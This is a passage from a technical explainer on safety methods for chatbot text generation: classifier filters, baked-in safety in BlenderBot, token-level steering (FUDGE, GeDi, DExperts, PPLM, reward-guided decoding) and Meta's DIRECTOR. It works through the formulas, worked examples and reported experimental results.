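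The keyword list is the weaker of the two checks. Xu and colleagues blocked their chatbot from using any word on a list of offensive terms. When the chatbot replied to messages from Reddit, the share of its responses that a safety classifier flagged fell only from 10.0% to 9.1% with one list and to 7.9% with another. The chatbot could still write offensive sentences using only permitted words. A list does catch certain words reliably, which may be why Meta kept one as a backup.

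### Why not train safety into the model?

BlenderBot 3's predecessor, BlenderBot 2, had what its developers call "baked-in" safety, a method Xu and colleagues developed in 2020. They ran a safety classifier over the chatbot's training conversations, and wherever it flagged the last message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a change of subject. They then trained the chatbot on the edited conversations so that it learned to change the subject without a classifier running while people use it.

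Shuster and colleagues went back to a separate classifier because it had been safer and no less engaging in the 2020 experiments. The fairest comparison in those experiments used the same classifier in both roles. People judged the responses to the 180 provocative conversations, where the chatbot with no safety measures had scored 55.0%.

| Classifier | Acceptable responses when used to edit the training data | Acceptable responses when used as a separate filter |
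|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 75.6% | 87.2% |
| Trained on human and machine labels | 78.3% | 83.9% |

The filter did better with both classifiers. The difference in the second row is only about ten responses out of 180, which could be chance, but the difference in the first row is about twice as large.

The best single classifier had also been trained on conversations in which people provoked chatbots. With it as the filter, 94.4% of responses were acceptable, and adding a second classifier for sensitive topics such as politics raised this to 96.6%. The remaining failures were mostly mild. With or without the second classifier, the raters thought most people would object to 0.6% of responses, compared with 12.2% for the unprotected chatbot. However, Xu and colleagues didn't try baking this classifier into a model, so the gap between 94.4% and 78.3% reflects a better classifier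 as well as a different way of using it. The classifier had also been trained on the same type of conversation as the test.

The researchers needed human judges to measure safety. If they had used the classifier that filtered the responses, every response that got through would have counted as safe by definition.

A filter is also easier to adjust. Developers can change its threshold in a moment, but they have to retrain a baked-in model to change its behavior, which depends on how many edited examples it saw in training. When Xu and colleagues gave these examples a low weight, the chatbot changed the subject in 0.2% of its replies to Reddit messages. At the highest weight they tried, it did so in 66.1%. A model trained this way from the beginning did so in 97.2%, but only 68.3% of its responses to the provocative conversations were acceptable.

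The main argument for baked-in safety is that nobody can switch it off. A separate filter needs extra computation, and anyone who downloads the language model can leave the filter out. This was a concern for BlenderBot 3 because Meta released the two smaller versions of the model publicly. The safety layer protected visitors to Meta's website, but not people talking to a copy that someone else was running without it.

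### What does changing the subject cost?

A chatbot that changed the subject after every message would score very well on a safety test but be useless. Judging the 94.4% result therefore also requires knowing how often the chatbot interrupts normal conversations and how much people mind.

In Xu and colleagues' system, the chatbot changed the subject by picking one of 1,087 safe topics at random and asking whether the user would like to talk about it. For example, when one user admitted to stealing from people in the park, the chatbot asked whether they would like to talk about Cheetos.

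To measure whether filtering made the chatbot less appealing to talk to, the researchers had people chat normally with each version. Other people then read pairs of conversations, one with a filtered chatbot and one with the original, and chose which chatbot they would rather talk to for a long time. The table shows how often they chose the filtered version and how often that version changed the subject.

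| Filter | Replies that changed the subject | Preferred to the original chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 2.6% | 45% |
| Safety classifier trained on provoked bots | 0.3% | 47% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 8.0% | 37% |
| Safety and sensitive-topic classifiers | 8.0% | 50% |

Only the 37% is a statistically significant loss. The classifier that produced it flagged any mention of politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, sex or relationships, whether or not it was offensive. Even infrequent changes of subject add up over a conversation. If they occur at random, a chatbot that changes the subject in 8.0% of its replies will do so at least once in 57% of ten-reply conversations. That falls to 3% of conversations if it changes the subject in only 0.3% of its replies.

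The chatbot in the last row changed the subject just as often without scoring lower, and the researchers couldn't explain why, so we can't conclude that people dislike frequent interruptions. The differences between these scores may also be partly noise. The results do support the claim that a good safety classifier does very little harm to friendly conversation, since it hardly ever intervenes.

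The wording of the replacement matters too. In the baked-in versions, people preferred the original chatbot 60% of the time when the replacement was a stock apology for not knowing what to say. When the replacement changed the subject, giving the user something to respond to, they preferred the original 54% of the time, which wasn't a significant difference.

None of this measures how a mistaken flag affects a person who has raised something serious. The people in these tests were paid to chat and probably didn't much care if the topic changed. Feedback from BlenderBot 3's real users gives only a hint. In early data from the largest version, users marked 1.15% of its messages as off topic or ignoring them, and 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. The first category could cover both sudden changes of subject and ordinary irrelevant replies, and Shuster and colleagues didn't count the two separately.

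A classifier can choose the replacement, rather than the system picking one at random. *Classification as Decoder* (Shleifer, Chablani and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that suggests replies for doctors to send to patients. Instead of generating text, it uses a classifier to choose the most suitable of 187 prepared replies, which experts can check and edit. If no reply seems likely enough to fit, the system can suggest nothing and leave the doctor to write one.

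Doctors compared the suggestions with what the original doctor had written in 775 conversations. They rated 12% of the classifier's choices as worse, compared with 18% of a language model's replies. Choosing from 187 replies works here because doctors often need to say similar things, such as asking how long a symptom has lasted. An open-ended chatbot would need far more replies to do as well, so its developers let a language model write the text and use the classifier to check it.

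## How can a classifier steer each word as it is chosen?

A classifier that checks finished responses can only choose among them. But a response often goes wrong at a single word, and rejecting it also discards the good text before that word. A classifier that acts as each word is chosen can keep that text and make a different next word more likely.

To steer each word, the classifier has to estimate, for each possible next token, how likely the finished response is to be acceptable if the system picks that token.

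### Deriving the rule

Let s be the conversation and the response so far, x a token that could come next, and A the event that the finished response is acceptable. The language model gives P(x | s). The system needs P(x | s, A), the probability of x among only those responses that end up acceptable. Bayes' theorem connects the two:

P(x | s, A) = P(x | s) × P(A | s, x) / P(A | s)

The divisor, P(A | s), is the same for every x, so it has no effect on how the tokens compare with each other. We can drop it and rescale the results to add up to 1:

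P(x | s, A) ∝ P(x | s) × P(A | s, x)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The language model supplies the first factor and the classifier supplies the second, which gives the soft veto described earlier with γ = 1.

Suppose the response so far is "You are". The language model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.5, "late" 0.3 and "kind" 0.2, and the classifier scores them 0.05, 0.8 and 0.9. Multiplying each probability by its score gives 0.025, 0.24 and 0.18, which add up to 0.445. That total is P(A | s), so a response that begins "You are" has a 44.5% chance of turning out acceptable. Dividing each product by the total gives new probabilities of 0.06 for "stupid", 0.54 for "late" and 0.40 for "kind".

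If both sets of probabilities were exact, applying this rule at every token would give the same results as drawing complete responses and discarding the bad ones. When the formulas for all the tokens are multiplied together, the classifier's score after each token cancels the divisor at the next step, leaving only the score of the finished response and the divisor from the start. For an acceptable response y, the result is p(y)/a, just as in rejection sampling. Exact steering would need only one draw, whereas rejection sampling, as Yang and Klein (2021) point out in *FUDGE*, could in principle do the same job but may be very inefficient.

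If the classifier's scores were exact, the remaining 6% chance of "stupid" would also be harmless. A score of 0.05 would mean that one in twenty responses beginning "You are stupid" is acceptable, perhaps because it continues "-ly generous", and the later steps would steer the response towards one of those endings. A real classifier can't be relied on to do this, so many developers give its scores more weight.

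### What the guidance weight does

The extra weight comes from γ, the exponent on the classifier's score. The table shows γ's effect on the three words that could follow "You are".

| Next token | Language model (γ = 0) | Classifier score | γ = 1 | γ = 5 | γ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stupid | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 | under 0.000001 | almost 0 |
| late | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| kind | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

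At γ = 5 the probability of "stupid" is close to zero, but "kind" also becomes more likely than "late", although both words are harmless. The classifier's score for "kind" is 1.125 times its score for "late". Raised to the fifth power, that ratio becomes 1.8, which exceeds the factor of 1.5 by which the language model prefers "late". The order switches at a γ of about 3.4, and at γ = 20 the chatbot would say "kind" 88% of the time, even when replying to someone who has just missed a train.

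A difference between 0.8 and 0.9 may be just classifier error, and a high exponent γ magnifies it. Yang and Klein keep the exponent at 1 because a higher value would depart from Bayes' theorem. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses an exponent above 1 to push harder towards the desired class. This makes sense if the classifier is too lenient on bad words, but the exponent also applies to good ones.

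### The cost of scoring every token

An ordinary classifier reads one text and returns one score. To score every possible next token, the system has to add each one to the text and run the classifier again. With BlenderBot 3's vocabulary of 51,200 tokens, a 20-token response would take over a million classifier runs, compared with 20 runs of the language model.

The type of classifier also affects how much computation is needed. Some classifiers read text in both directions, so they have to process the whole text again when a token is added. A classifier that reads only from left to right can store its earlier calculations and process just the new token. The method in *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023) relies on this saving. With 20 candidate tokens at each step of a 100-token response, a classifier that starts again each time has to process about 101,000 tokens, while one that stores its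 calculations processes 2,000.

A system can reduce computation further by ignoring most of the vocabulary. Yang and Klein's method, FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), scores only the 200 tokens that the language model rates most likely. This loses little because nearly all the other tokens would make no sense. But a shortlist has the same weakness as a small pool of complete candidates. If every token on it leads to a bad response, the classifier can only promote the least bad one.

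Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021) developed PACER (Partial And Complete Efficient Re-ranking) in *Am I Me or You?* for chatbots that play characters in a fantasy game and sometimes speak as the wrong character. For example, a chatbot playing a guest at a farm told a thief, "I am your thief!" During beam search, at a sample of about 5% of positions, PACER uses a classifier to rescore the ten most likely next tokens for each partial response. The classifier then ranks the complete responses, and the system shows the best one. The early checks are meant to put better candidates into the final ranking, because beam search often returns nearly identical responses.

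### Scores from two language models

GeDi (Generative Discriminator) scores every token in the vocabulary at once. It uses a class-conditional language model, which predicts the next token differently depending on a label placed before the text. Krause and colleagues run this model twice at each step, once with the label for the desired class and once with the label for its opposite. Each run gives every token a probability, and they use Bayes' theorem to turn each token's two probabilities into a classifier score.

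Suppose that "You are" is equally common in acceptable and toxic text. With the "acceptable" label, the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.01, and with the "toxic" label it gives 0.19. The chance that a text continuing with "stupid" is acceptable is then

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.19) = 0.05

If "late" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, its score is 0.8, and if "kind" has 0.09 and 0.01, its score is 0.9. Two runs produce the same scores as the earlier example, and they would also cover the other 51,197 tokens. The full method also accounts for the rest of the response and adjusts for its length.

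Comparing the two runs also removes quirks of the training data. Krause and colleagues trained one version on positive and negative film reviews. When generating text directly, this model tended to turn any opening into a film review. When it guided another model, only the difference in tone remained, because a word like "cinematic" was about equally likely under both labels and so got no boost.

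GeDi combines this soft veto with a hard one. After reweighting the tokens, it removes the ones that score worst. It keeps every token above a set score and enough of the rest to preserve a minimum share of the total probability.

DExperts, from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, also compares two language models but never calculates a classifier's score. Liu and colleagues train an "expert" on acceptable text and an "anti-expert" on toxic text, then combine them with the original model:

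P(x) ∝ P(x | s) × [P_expert(x | s) / P_anti-expert(x | s)]^α

The exponent α plays the same role as γ. Wang and colleagues categorize this method as contrastive decoding because it contrasts two models rather than using a classifier.

The difference affects even harmless words. A classifier's score is at most 1, so it can raise a token's probability only by shrinking the others, whereas a ratio has no upper limit and can boost the token directly. With the probabilities from the GeDi example, the ratios are about 0.05 for "stupid", 4 for "late" and 9 for "kind". At α = 1, the probability of "kind" rises from 0.20 to 0.59, compared with 0.40 under the classifier rule at γ = 1. At α = 2, the setting Liu and colleagues chose for their main results, it reaches 0.77. DExperts therefore favours words typical of the expert's training text, as well as avoiding words typical of the anti-expert's.

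### Changing the language model's working state

The Plug and Play Language Model, or PPLM, changes a language model's activations instead of scoring candidate tokens. Activations are the intermediate results that the model stores as it reads a text and uses to predict what comes next. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) attach a small classifier to these activations and calculate a gradient, the direction in which a slight change would most increase the probability of the desired class. They shift the stored activations in that direction, usually three to ten times, and then recalculate the next-token probabilities. After "You are", the shift would lower the probability of "stupid", as if the earlier text had been friendlier.

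The classifier can have as few as about a thousand adjustable numbers, and the language model needs no retraining. Setting the strength to zero restores the original model exactly. But following the gradient can easily produce activations that satisfy the classifier without producing sensible text. Dathathri and colleagues guard against this by penalising changes that move the next-token probabilities far from the originals. They also blend the new probabilities with the old, giving the new ones a weight of 0.8 to 0.95.

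All this makes PPLM slow. Krause and colleagues timed a language model with 1.5 billion parameters as it wrote passages of 256 tokens. The model took 0.060 seconds per token on its own, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with PPLM, or about 15 seconds, 24 seconds and 13 minutes per passage. Newer hardware would shorten all three times, but PPLM would still have to repeat its calculations several times for every token.

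Liu and colleagues compared the methods on nontoxic prompts that might lead a model to write something toxic. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens and recorded whether Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier, flagged at least one. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a larger language model assigns the text a lower probability.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
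|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no steering | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 51.8% | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts, expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

PPLM made the text less fluent and barely safer, although Liu and colleagues tested it on only 1,000 prompts, compared with 10,000 for the other methods, because it required so much computation. GeDi more than halved the toxicity but had the worst perplexity. The expert in DExperts mainly improved fluency. Without it, DExperts still avoided most toxic text, but its perplexity rose from 32.4 to 52.0.

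Human raters saw a smaller advantage. They judged DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic, and found the two equally fluent. The test compared single continuations of ordinary prompts, so in many pairs neither text was likely to be toxic.

DExperts also needs little data. Training on about 650 toxic comments for three minutes on one graphics processor was enough to reduce toxicity to roughly GeDi's level. Because DExperts needs only the original model's output probabilities, Liu and colleagues could apply it to a version of GPT-3 available to them only through OpenAI's interface, which returned just the top 100 tokens at each step. It reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%.

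### Judging an unfinished sentence

A classifier that steers each word has to score prefixes, the parts of a response written so far, but most labelled data consists of complete messages. A classifier trained only on complete messages may give unreliable scores to a prefix such as "You are", which could begin an insult or a compliment.

Some rules avoid this difficulty because a violation is visible as soon as it happens. For example, a chatbot can obey a list of banned words by never choosing one. Yang and Klein call such rules "prefix-checkable", and note that many interesting qualities, such as formality, don't work this way. Kindness doesn't either, since "Maybe some people" could begin a kind remark or a cruel one.

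FUDGE deals with this by training the classifier to predict how the text will end. Yang and Klein cut off each labelled example after every token and give each resulting prefix the label of the finished text. The harmless words at the start of an insult are therefore labelled bad, as in DIRECTOR's training data, but the classifier learns the average label for each prefix. If 100 training messages begin "You are" and 30 of them are toxic, that prefix has 70 good labels and 30 bad ones, and the classifier minimises its loss by scoring it 0.7.

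A classifier trained this way can plan ahead. In one test, FUDGE had to complete rhyming couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with a second line of exactly ten syllables. One first line ended in "I fear", and FUDGE's line ended "That's pretty clear." Writing "clear" right after "That's" would have left the line two syllables short, so FUDGE wrote "pretty" first. It met all the requirements in 44% of cases, compared with 21% for a language model trained for the task.

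The score still depends on which texts the classifier learned from. Bayes' theorem requires the probability that this particular language model will finish the response acceptably. In the couplet test, Yang and Klein trained the classifiers on text from the same model they were steering, which fits the theory well. Toxicity classifiers usually learn from messages that people wrote. If people often follow "You are" with an insult but the chatbot rarely does, the classifier will needlessly steer the chatbot away from "You are".

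Shuster and colleagues measured how much training on prefixes helps. Their classifier took a message from the fantasy game and the four messages before it, and predicted which of 427 characters wrote the message. They trained one version on complete messages and another on messages cut off at various points.

| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on complete messages | Accuracy on partial messages |
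|---|---|---|
| Complete messages | 86.5% | 75.3% |
| Partial messages | 84.3% | 80.5% |

Training on partial messages raised the classifier's accuracy on them by about five percentage points and lowered its accuracy on complete ones by about two. The classifier remained less accurate on partial messages, and no training could be expected to fix that entirely, because a half-written message often doesn't yet contain the words that would identify the speaker. In PACER, this classifier lowered the share of messages in which the chatbot mistook its identity from 6.5% to 4.3%, compared with 5.6% for reranking alone.

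### Guidance from reward models

Many recent methods replace the classifier with a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score how good a response is. Its score r can be any number, positive or negative. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the general form of the rule:

score(x) = log P(x | s) + w × r(s, x)

Here w is a weight like γ. Turning the scores back into probabilities gives P(x | s) × e^(w × r), rescaled to add up to 1. If r is the logarithm of a classifier's probability and w equals γ, this is the earlier rule. A reward model can combine helpfulness, style and safety in one score, but someone still has to choose the weights. The 2026 method sets the balance between reward and safety from a stated safety constraint, so developers don't have to tune it by hand.

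Reward models make the prefix problem worse. They usually learn from pairs of finished responses in which people preferred one to the other. The loss for each pair is

L = −log σ(r(preferred response) − r(other response))

where σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher, but it doesn't involve the score of any unfinished response. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained this way may give prefixes arbitrary scores. In an extreme case, it could rate every finished response perfectly and give every prefix zero. All the candidate tokens would then tie until the last one, and the "guided" response would be unguided almost to the end. Their remedy is close to FUDGE's. They cut both responses to the same length and train the model to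 prefer the beginning of the better one.

But a prefix can have good and bad endings, so it isn't obvious what its score should be. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) give an example with two prefixes in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. One leads half the time to a response worth 6 and half the time to one worth −6, so its average is 0. The other always leads to a response worth 4. A method that scores prefixes by their average will choose the second and miss the best response. They argue that a prefix should get the score of its best possible ending.

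That makes sense if the later steps can reliably steer to the best ending. If they can't, the first prefix carries a large risk of a response worth −6, and a chatbot that has to avoid harmful text might do better to accept a response worth 4. Scoring by the best ending also gives up the rule's original justification, because the classifier's factor in Bayes' theorem is an average over the ways the language model might continue.

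The 2025 method is also faster. Earlier reward models had to run once for each candidate token, but its reward model scores the entire vocabulary in a single run, as DIRECTOR's classifier did in 2022. On TLDR, a summarisation dataset, this cut the average time per text from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. In *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025), a small language model drafts text for a larger one and a reward model helps to select from the drafts. This reduced delays by up to 28% on mathematics and other reasoning tests.

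### Steering only when necessary

Reweighting changes the probability of every token at every step, even when the response would have been fine without it. Some researchers now try to intervene less. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) returns to using gradients, now from a reward model, and builds on evidence that steering can work well even when limited to the points where the language model is uncertain.

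*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) returns to a hard veto. Its classifier estimates the probability that the language model will finish the response safely after a given token, and the system blocks tokens that score below a threshold c. With c = 0.5, it blocks "stupid" after "You are". Errors in the scores matter only if they move a token across the threshold, so a small error in the score for "kind" changes nothing.

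The system applies the veto by rejection sampling on single tokens, with a limit on the number of draws. If the classifier rejects every draw, the system uses the token with the highest score, so it can still output an unsafe token.

The threshold also limits how often the filter disturbs responses that would have been safe anyway. Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses, of which 900 are safe and 100 unsafe, and c = 0.5. Consider all the responses whose score falls below 0.5 at some point. If the scores are accurate, more than half of these end up unsafe. Since only 100 responses are unsafe in total, fewer than 100 safe ones can be in the group, which is about 11% of the 900. With c = 0.2, at least four in five of the group must be unsafe, so the filter can disturb at most 25 safe responses, or 2.8%. In general, if p is the share of responses that are safe, the limit for a single prompt is

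share of safe responses disturbed ≤ [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − p) / p]

Real scores aren't accurate enough to guarantee this, so Einbinder and colleagues also show how to set the threshold using a separate collection of responses known to be safe.

They then tested how well the filter works with a poor classifier by adding random noise to the classifier's scores. They compared it with controlled decoding, which reweights tokens by e^(λ × score), using the same classifier for both. The table gives the percentage of responses that a language model judged harmless, on prompts from three datasets. A noise level of 1 means the noise varied as much as the scores.

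| Dataset and method | No noise | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

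Without steering, the figures were 84%, 76% and 86%. The filter did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, but many of the differences are small, and each figure has a standard error of roughly two to three percentage points. On HH-RLHF, the filter scored highest with the most noise, which is probably chance. The 14-point gap on PKU-SafeRLHF without noise is too large to explain by chance.

The settings may explain part of it. Controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings in the main experiments. According to the formula, a token with a perfect safety score gains only 22% at this setting relative to one with a score of zero. The filter's threshold on PKU-SafeRLHF allowed it to disturb up to 85% of safe responses. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings to match the two methods on an estimate of how safe each token had to be, but this didn't match them on how much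 they interfered. The model that judged the responses had also labelled the classifier's training data, so the results may overstate how much safer people would find the responses.

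## How does DIRECTOR join the two in one network?

FUDGE and GeDi run a second model beside the language model, which takes extra memory and slows the generation of every token. DIRECTOR puts the language model and the classifier in a single network, so one run gives both the probability of every possible next token and the classifier's score for it. DIRECTOR then combines the two with the soft-veto formula.

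### One network, two heads

Most of DIRECTOR is an ordinary transformer, the type of neural network used in nearly all current language models. Its stack of layers turns the conversation and the response so far into a list of numbers, h, representing that text. In the version with 400 million parameters, h contains 1,024 numbers.

A language model normally has one "head", a final layer that turns h into next-token probabilities. DIRECTOR has two, and each stores its own list of 1,024 numbers for every token in the vocabulary. To score a token, a head multiplies the token's list by h, number by number, and adds up the results. If u and w are the lists stored in the two heads, the outputs for a token x are

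P_LM(x) = e^(u_x · h) / Σ e^(u_v · h)

P_class(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w_x · h))

The first formula, the softmax, divides by a sum over every token v in the vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1 and one token can gain only if others lose. The second, the sigmoid, scores each token separately, from 0 to 1. After "You are", the classifier head can give "late" 0.8 and "kind" 0.9 because both are acceptable, which a softmax could not do because the two scores add up to more than 1.

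DIRECTOR processes "You are" once, rather than processing "You are stupid", "You are late" and "You are kind" separately. It then compares the result with the list of numbers that the classifier head stores for each possible next word. Scoring the whole vocabulary therefore takes about as much computation as the language-model head already needs, which is a small part of the total in a large network.

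The extra head is also fairly small. For a vocabulary the size of BlenderBot 3's, it would have about 52 million adjustable numbers (1,024 × 51,200), while the separate classifier that Arora and colleagues used for comparison has 300 million. But a candidate word never passes through the network's layers, so the head is less able to account for how that word would change the meaning of the sentence.

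### Training both heads together

DIRECTOR learns from two kinds of data in alternation. A batch of ordinary text trains the language-model head to predict the next token, and a batch of labelled text trains the classifier head to predict each token's label. The combined loss is

L = L_LM + γ × L_class

where L_LM is the usual language-model loss and L_class is −log P(correct label). Suppose that "You are stupid" appears in the labelled data as a toxic message, and the classifier head gives "stupid" a score of 0.6 for being acceptable. The probability of the correct label is 0.4, so the loss is 0.92. Lowering the score to 0.05 would reduce the loss to 0.05. The language-model loss doesn't apply to labelled batches, so this example doesn't teach the model to write insults.

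The labelled text contains only one next word at each position. In the example, "stupid" has a label, but "late", "kind" and every other token have none, so their scores could take almost any value. Arora and colleagues therefore tried adding a penalty they call explicit label normalisation, which pulls all the unlabelled scores towards 0.5. It is the average of (score − 0.5)² over the unlabelled tokens.

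This matters because decoding magnifies differences between scores. If an unlabelled word scored 0.9 and a word the classifier had learned was harmless scored 0.6, a γ of 5 would make the unlabelled word 7.6 times more likely relative to the harmless one. If the unlabelled word scored 0.5, the classifier would favour the harmless word. But the penalty could also work against unusual words. If a rare word stays at 0.5 while a common, harmless one reaches 0.95, a γ of 5 makes the rare word about 25 times less likely relative to the common one.

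The paper uses γ for two settings. In training, γ controls how much the classification loss counts, and in decoding it is the guidance weight, the exponent on the classifier's score. The best model for avoiding toxicity used a γ of 0.2 in training and 5 in decoding, although another part of the appendix gives the training value as 0.1. The best model for avoiding contradictions used 0.5 and 1, and the best model for avoiding repetition used 0.1 and 0.8. A token with a classifier score of 0.1 keeps about 16% of its original weight when the exponent is 0.8, but only 0.001% when it is 5.

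Arora and colleagues found that a low γ in training and a high one in decoding gave the safest responses. The quality of the text fell steadily as the decoding γ rose.

### Why not leave the language model alone?

DIRECTOR trains its language model and classifier together, although Meta's description of two mechanisms that "must agree" may suggest that developers add a separately trained classifier to a finished language model. Both losses change the shared layers, so learning to recognise toxic text also changes the network that writes the responses.

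Arora and colleagues also tested the simpler arrangement, freezing the language model and training only the classifier head. On toxic prompts, an evaluation classifier rated 77.5% of this version's responses safe, compared with 90.3% when both heads trained the shared layers. The frozen version's responses were also more repetitive. The scores were much closer for contradictions, at 91.4% for the frozen version and 92.1% for the other.

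The likely reason is that h contains what the model needs to predict the next word, which isn't always enough to judge whether that word is acceptable. In preliminary experiments, giving the classifier extra layers of its own improved its accuracy but used more memory and made the model somewhat slower.

One advantage of freezing the language model is that setting γ to zero during decoding restores the original model exactly. After joint training, setting γ to zero switches off the classifier but leaves the changes to the shared layers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that joint training sometimes made the language-model head slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and suggest that larger models might not have this problem. Some developers still prefer to freeze the model. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026), for example, adds a scoring head to a frozen model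 that recommends products.

### Responding to toxic comments

The main safety experiment used a 400-million-parameter version of BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, trained on Reddit. Arora and colleagues gave it toxic comments from Wikipedia as if a user had written them. The original chatbot often gave toxic replies, sometimes repeating the same insults.

The researchers compared DIRECTOR with three methods that use a separate classifier: FUDGE, PACER and a reranker that chose among the complete responses from beam search. In this test, FUDGE scored only ten tokens at each step instead of 200.

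The DIRECTOR paper checks that the chatbot can still hold a normal conversation by measuring how many words its replies share with human replies in ConvAI2, the collection of friendly conversations. This score is also called F1, but it measures word overlap, not a classifier's accuracy. If the human reply is "I love my dog" and the chatbot writes "I love cats", the replies have four and three words and share two, so the F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 3), or about 0.57.

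| Method | Responses rated safe | F1 in friendly conversation | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 60.7% | 0.159 | 0.228 |
| Reranker | 74.6% | 0.153 | 0.247 |
| FUDGE | 62.8% | 0.154 | 1.988 |
| PACER | 73.1% | 0.155 | 3.726 |
| DIRECTOR | 90.3% | 0.156 | 0.316 |
| DIRECTOR with label normalisation | 93.3% | 0.158 | 0.286 |

DIRECTOR was much safer than the other methods and six to twelve times as fast as FUDGE and PACER. It was somewhat slower than the original chatbot, but the exact difference is uncertain. The frozen version took 0.523 seconds even though it has the same two heads, so something besides the design, such as the length of the responses, must have affected the timings.

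The F1 scores are less informative. They are all low because any message has many good replies, and most share few words with the one a particular person wrote. We could probably use the scores to detect a chatbot that had stopped making sense, but not one that had become a little dull.

The safety scores came from a classifier that the paper calls independent, but its appendix states that the reranker used the same one. This gave the reranker an advantage, because it could choose the candidate response that the classifier scored highest, yet its safety score was still only 74.6%. Unlike DIRECTOR, the reranker was limited to those candidates, so if it always picked the one with the highest score, all of them must have failed in about a quarter of the conversations.

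Arora and colleagues trained the evaluation classifier on the same three collections of labelled messages they used for DIRECTOR's classifier head, so both may miss the same kinds of toxic text.

### What did people think of the responses?

To check the classifier's verdict, Arora and colleagues had people judge responses to 150 of the toxic comments.

| | Rated safe by people | Rated safe by the classifier, on the full test |
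|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 54 of 150 (36%) | 60.7% |
| DIRECTOR | 107 of 150 (71%) | 90.3% |

The improvement was larger in human ratings than in the classifier's scores, at 35 percentage points compared with 30. People also preferred DIRECTOR's response in 67 cases and the original chatbot's in 17, with 66 ties. The improvement therefore doesn't come only from training and testing on similar data.

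But the classifier greatly overestimated how safe both chatbots were. It rated about one in ten of DIRECTOR's responses unsafe, while people objected to nearly three in ten. With only 150 responses, each human figure could be off by seven or eight points by chance, which isn't enough to explain differences of 19 and 25 points.

Part of the reason may be that a reply can agree with an insult without containing one. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) give an example in *The CRINGE Loss* from their own run of DIRECTOR. When a user made pig noises and called someone a pig, the chatbot said it was glad it wasn't the only one "who thought this was a pig". None of those words is offensive, but most people would object to the reply.

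### Avoiding contradictions

For the contradiction experiment, Arora and colleagues trained BlenderBot on a mixture of friendly conversations, then trained DIRECTOR's classifier head on DECODE, a collection of deliberately written contradictions. They used a separate classifier to measure how often the responses were free of contradictions.

The original chatbot scored 77.0%, the reranker 87.0%, FUDGE 88.0%, PACER 91.5% and DIRECTOR 92.1%. Label normalisation raised DIRECTOR's score to 94.2%. DIRECTOR's lead over PACER is small, and PACER had a slightly higher F1 (0.177 against 0.171). But DIRECTOR was much faster, taking 0.19 seconds per response, about the same as the original chatbot, while PACER took 7.6 seconds.

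People didn't check these results, and a chatbot can avoid contradicting itself by saying little about what came before. In one example, a user asks when the other speaker last made an omelette with bacon for breakfast. DIRECTOR's reply contradicts nothing but doesn't answer the question. It begins "Yes, it was delicious!" and goes on to ask what the user does for a living.

### Avoiding repetition

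The repetition experiment used GPT-2 to continue news articles and other texts. A program supplied the training labels.

Arora and colleagues compared DIRECTOR with two forms of unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of unwanted tokens. The token-level form penalises individual tokens in the training text. The sequence-level form has the model generate text during training and penalises repeated sequences, which takes more computation. They also tried beam blocking, which forbids the model to use the same three-token sequence twice. The repeat score in the table combines repeats of one to five tokens, and lower is better.

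| Method | Repeat score | Repeated three-token sequences | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 74.8 | 15.0 | 51 |
| Token-level unlikelihood training | 32.1 | 4.1 | 37 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood training | 16.3 | 1.1 | 30 |
| Beam blocking | 21.0 | 0.2 | 44 |
| DIRECTOR, best version | 20.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| DIRECTOR, fixed length | 36.0 | 2.1 | 52 |

DIRECTOR repeated itself far less than plain GPT-2, about as much as beam blocking, and slightly more than sequence-level unlikelihood training. Some of the improvement over GPT-2 comes from its shorter texts, which have less room for repetition. When the researchers made DIRECTOR write 52 tokens, its repeat score rose to 36.0, still less than half of GPT-2's.

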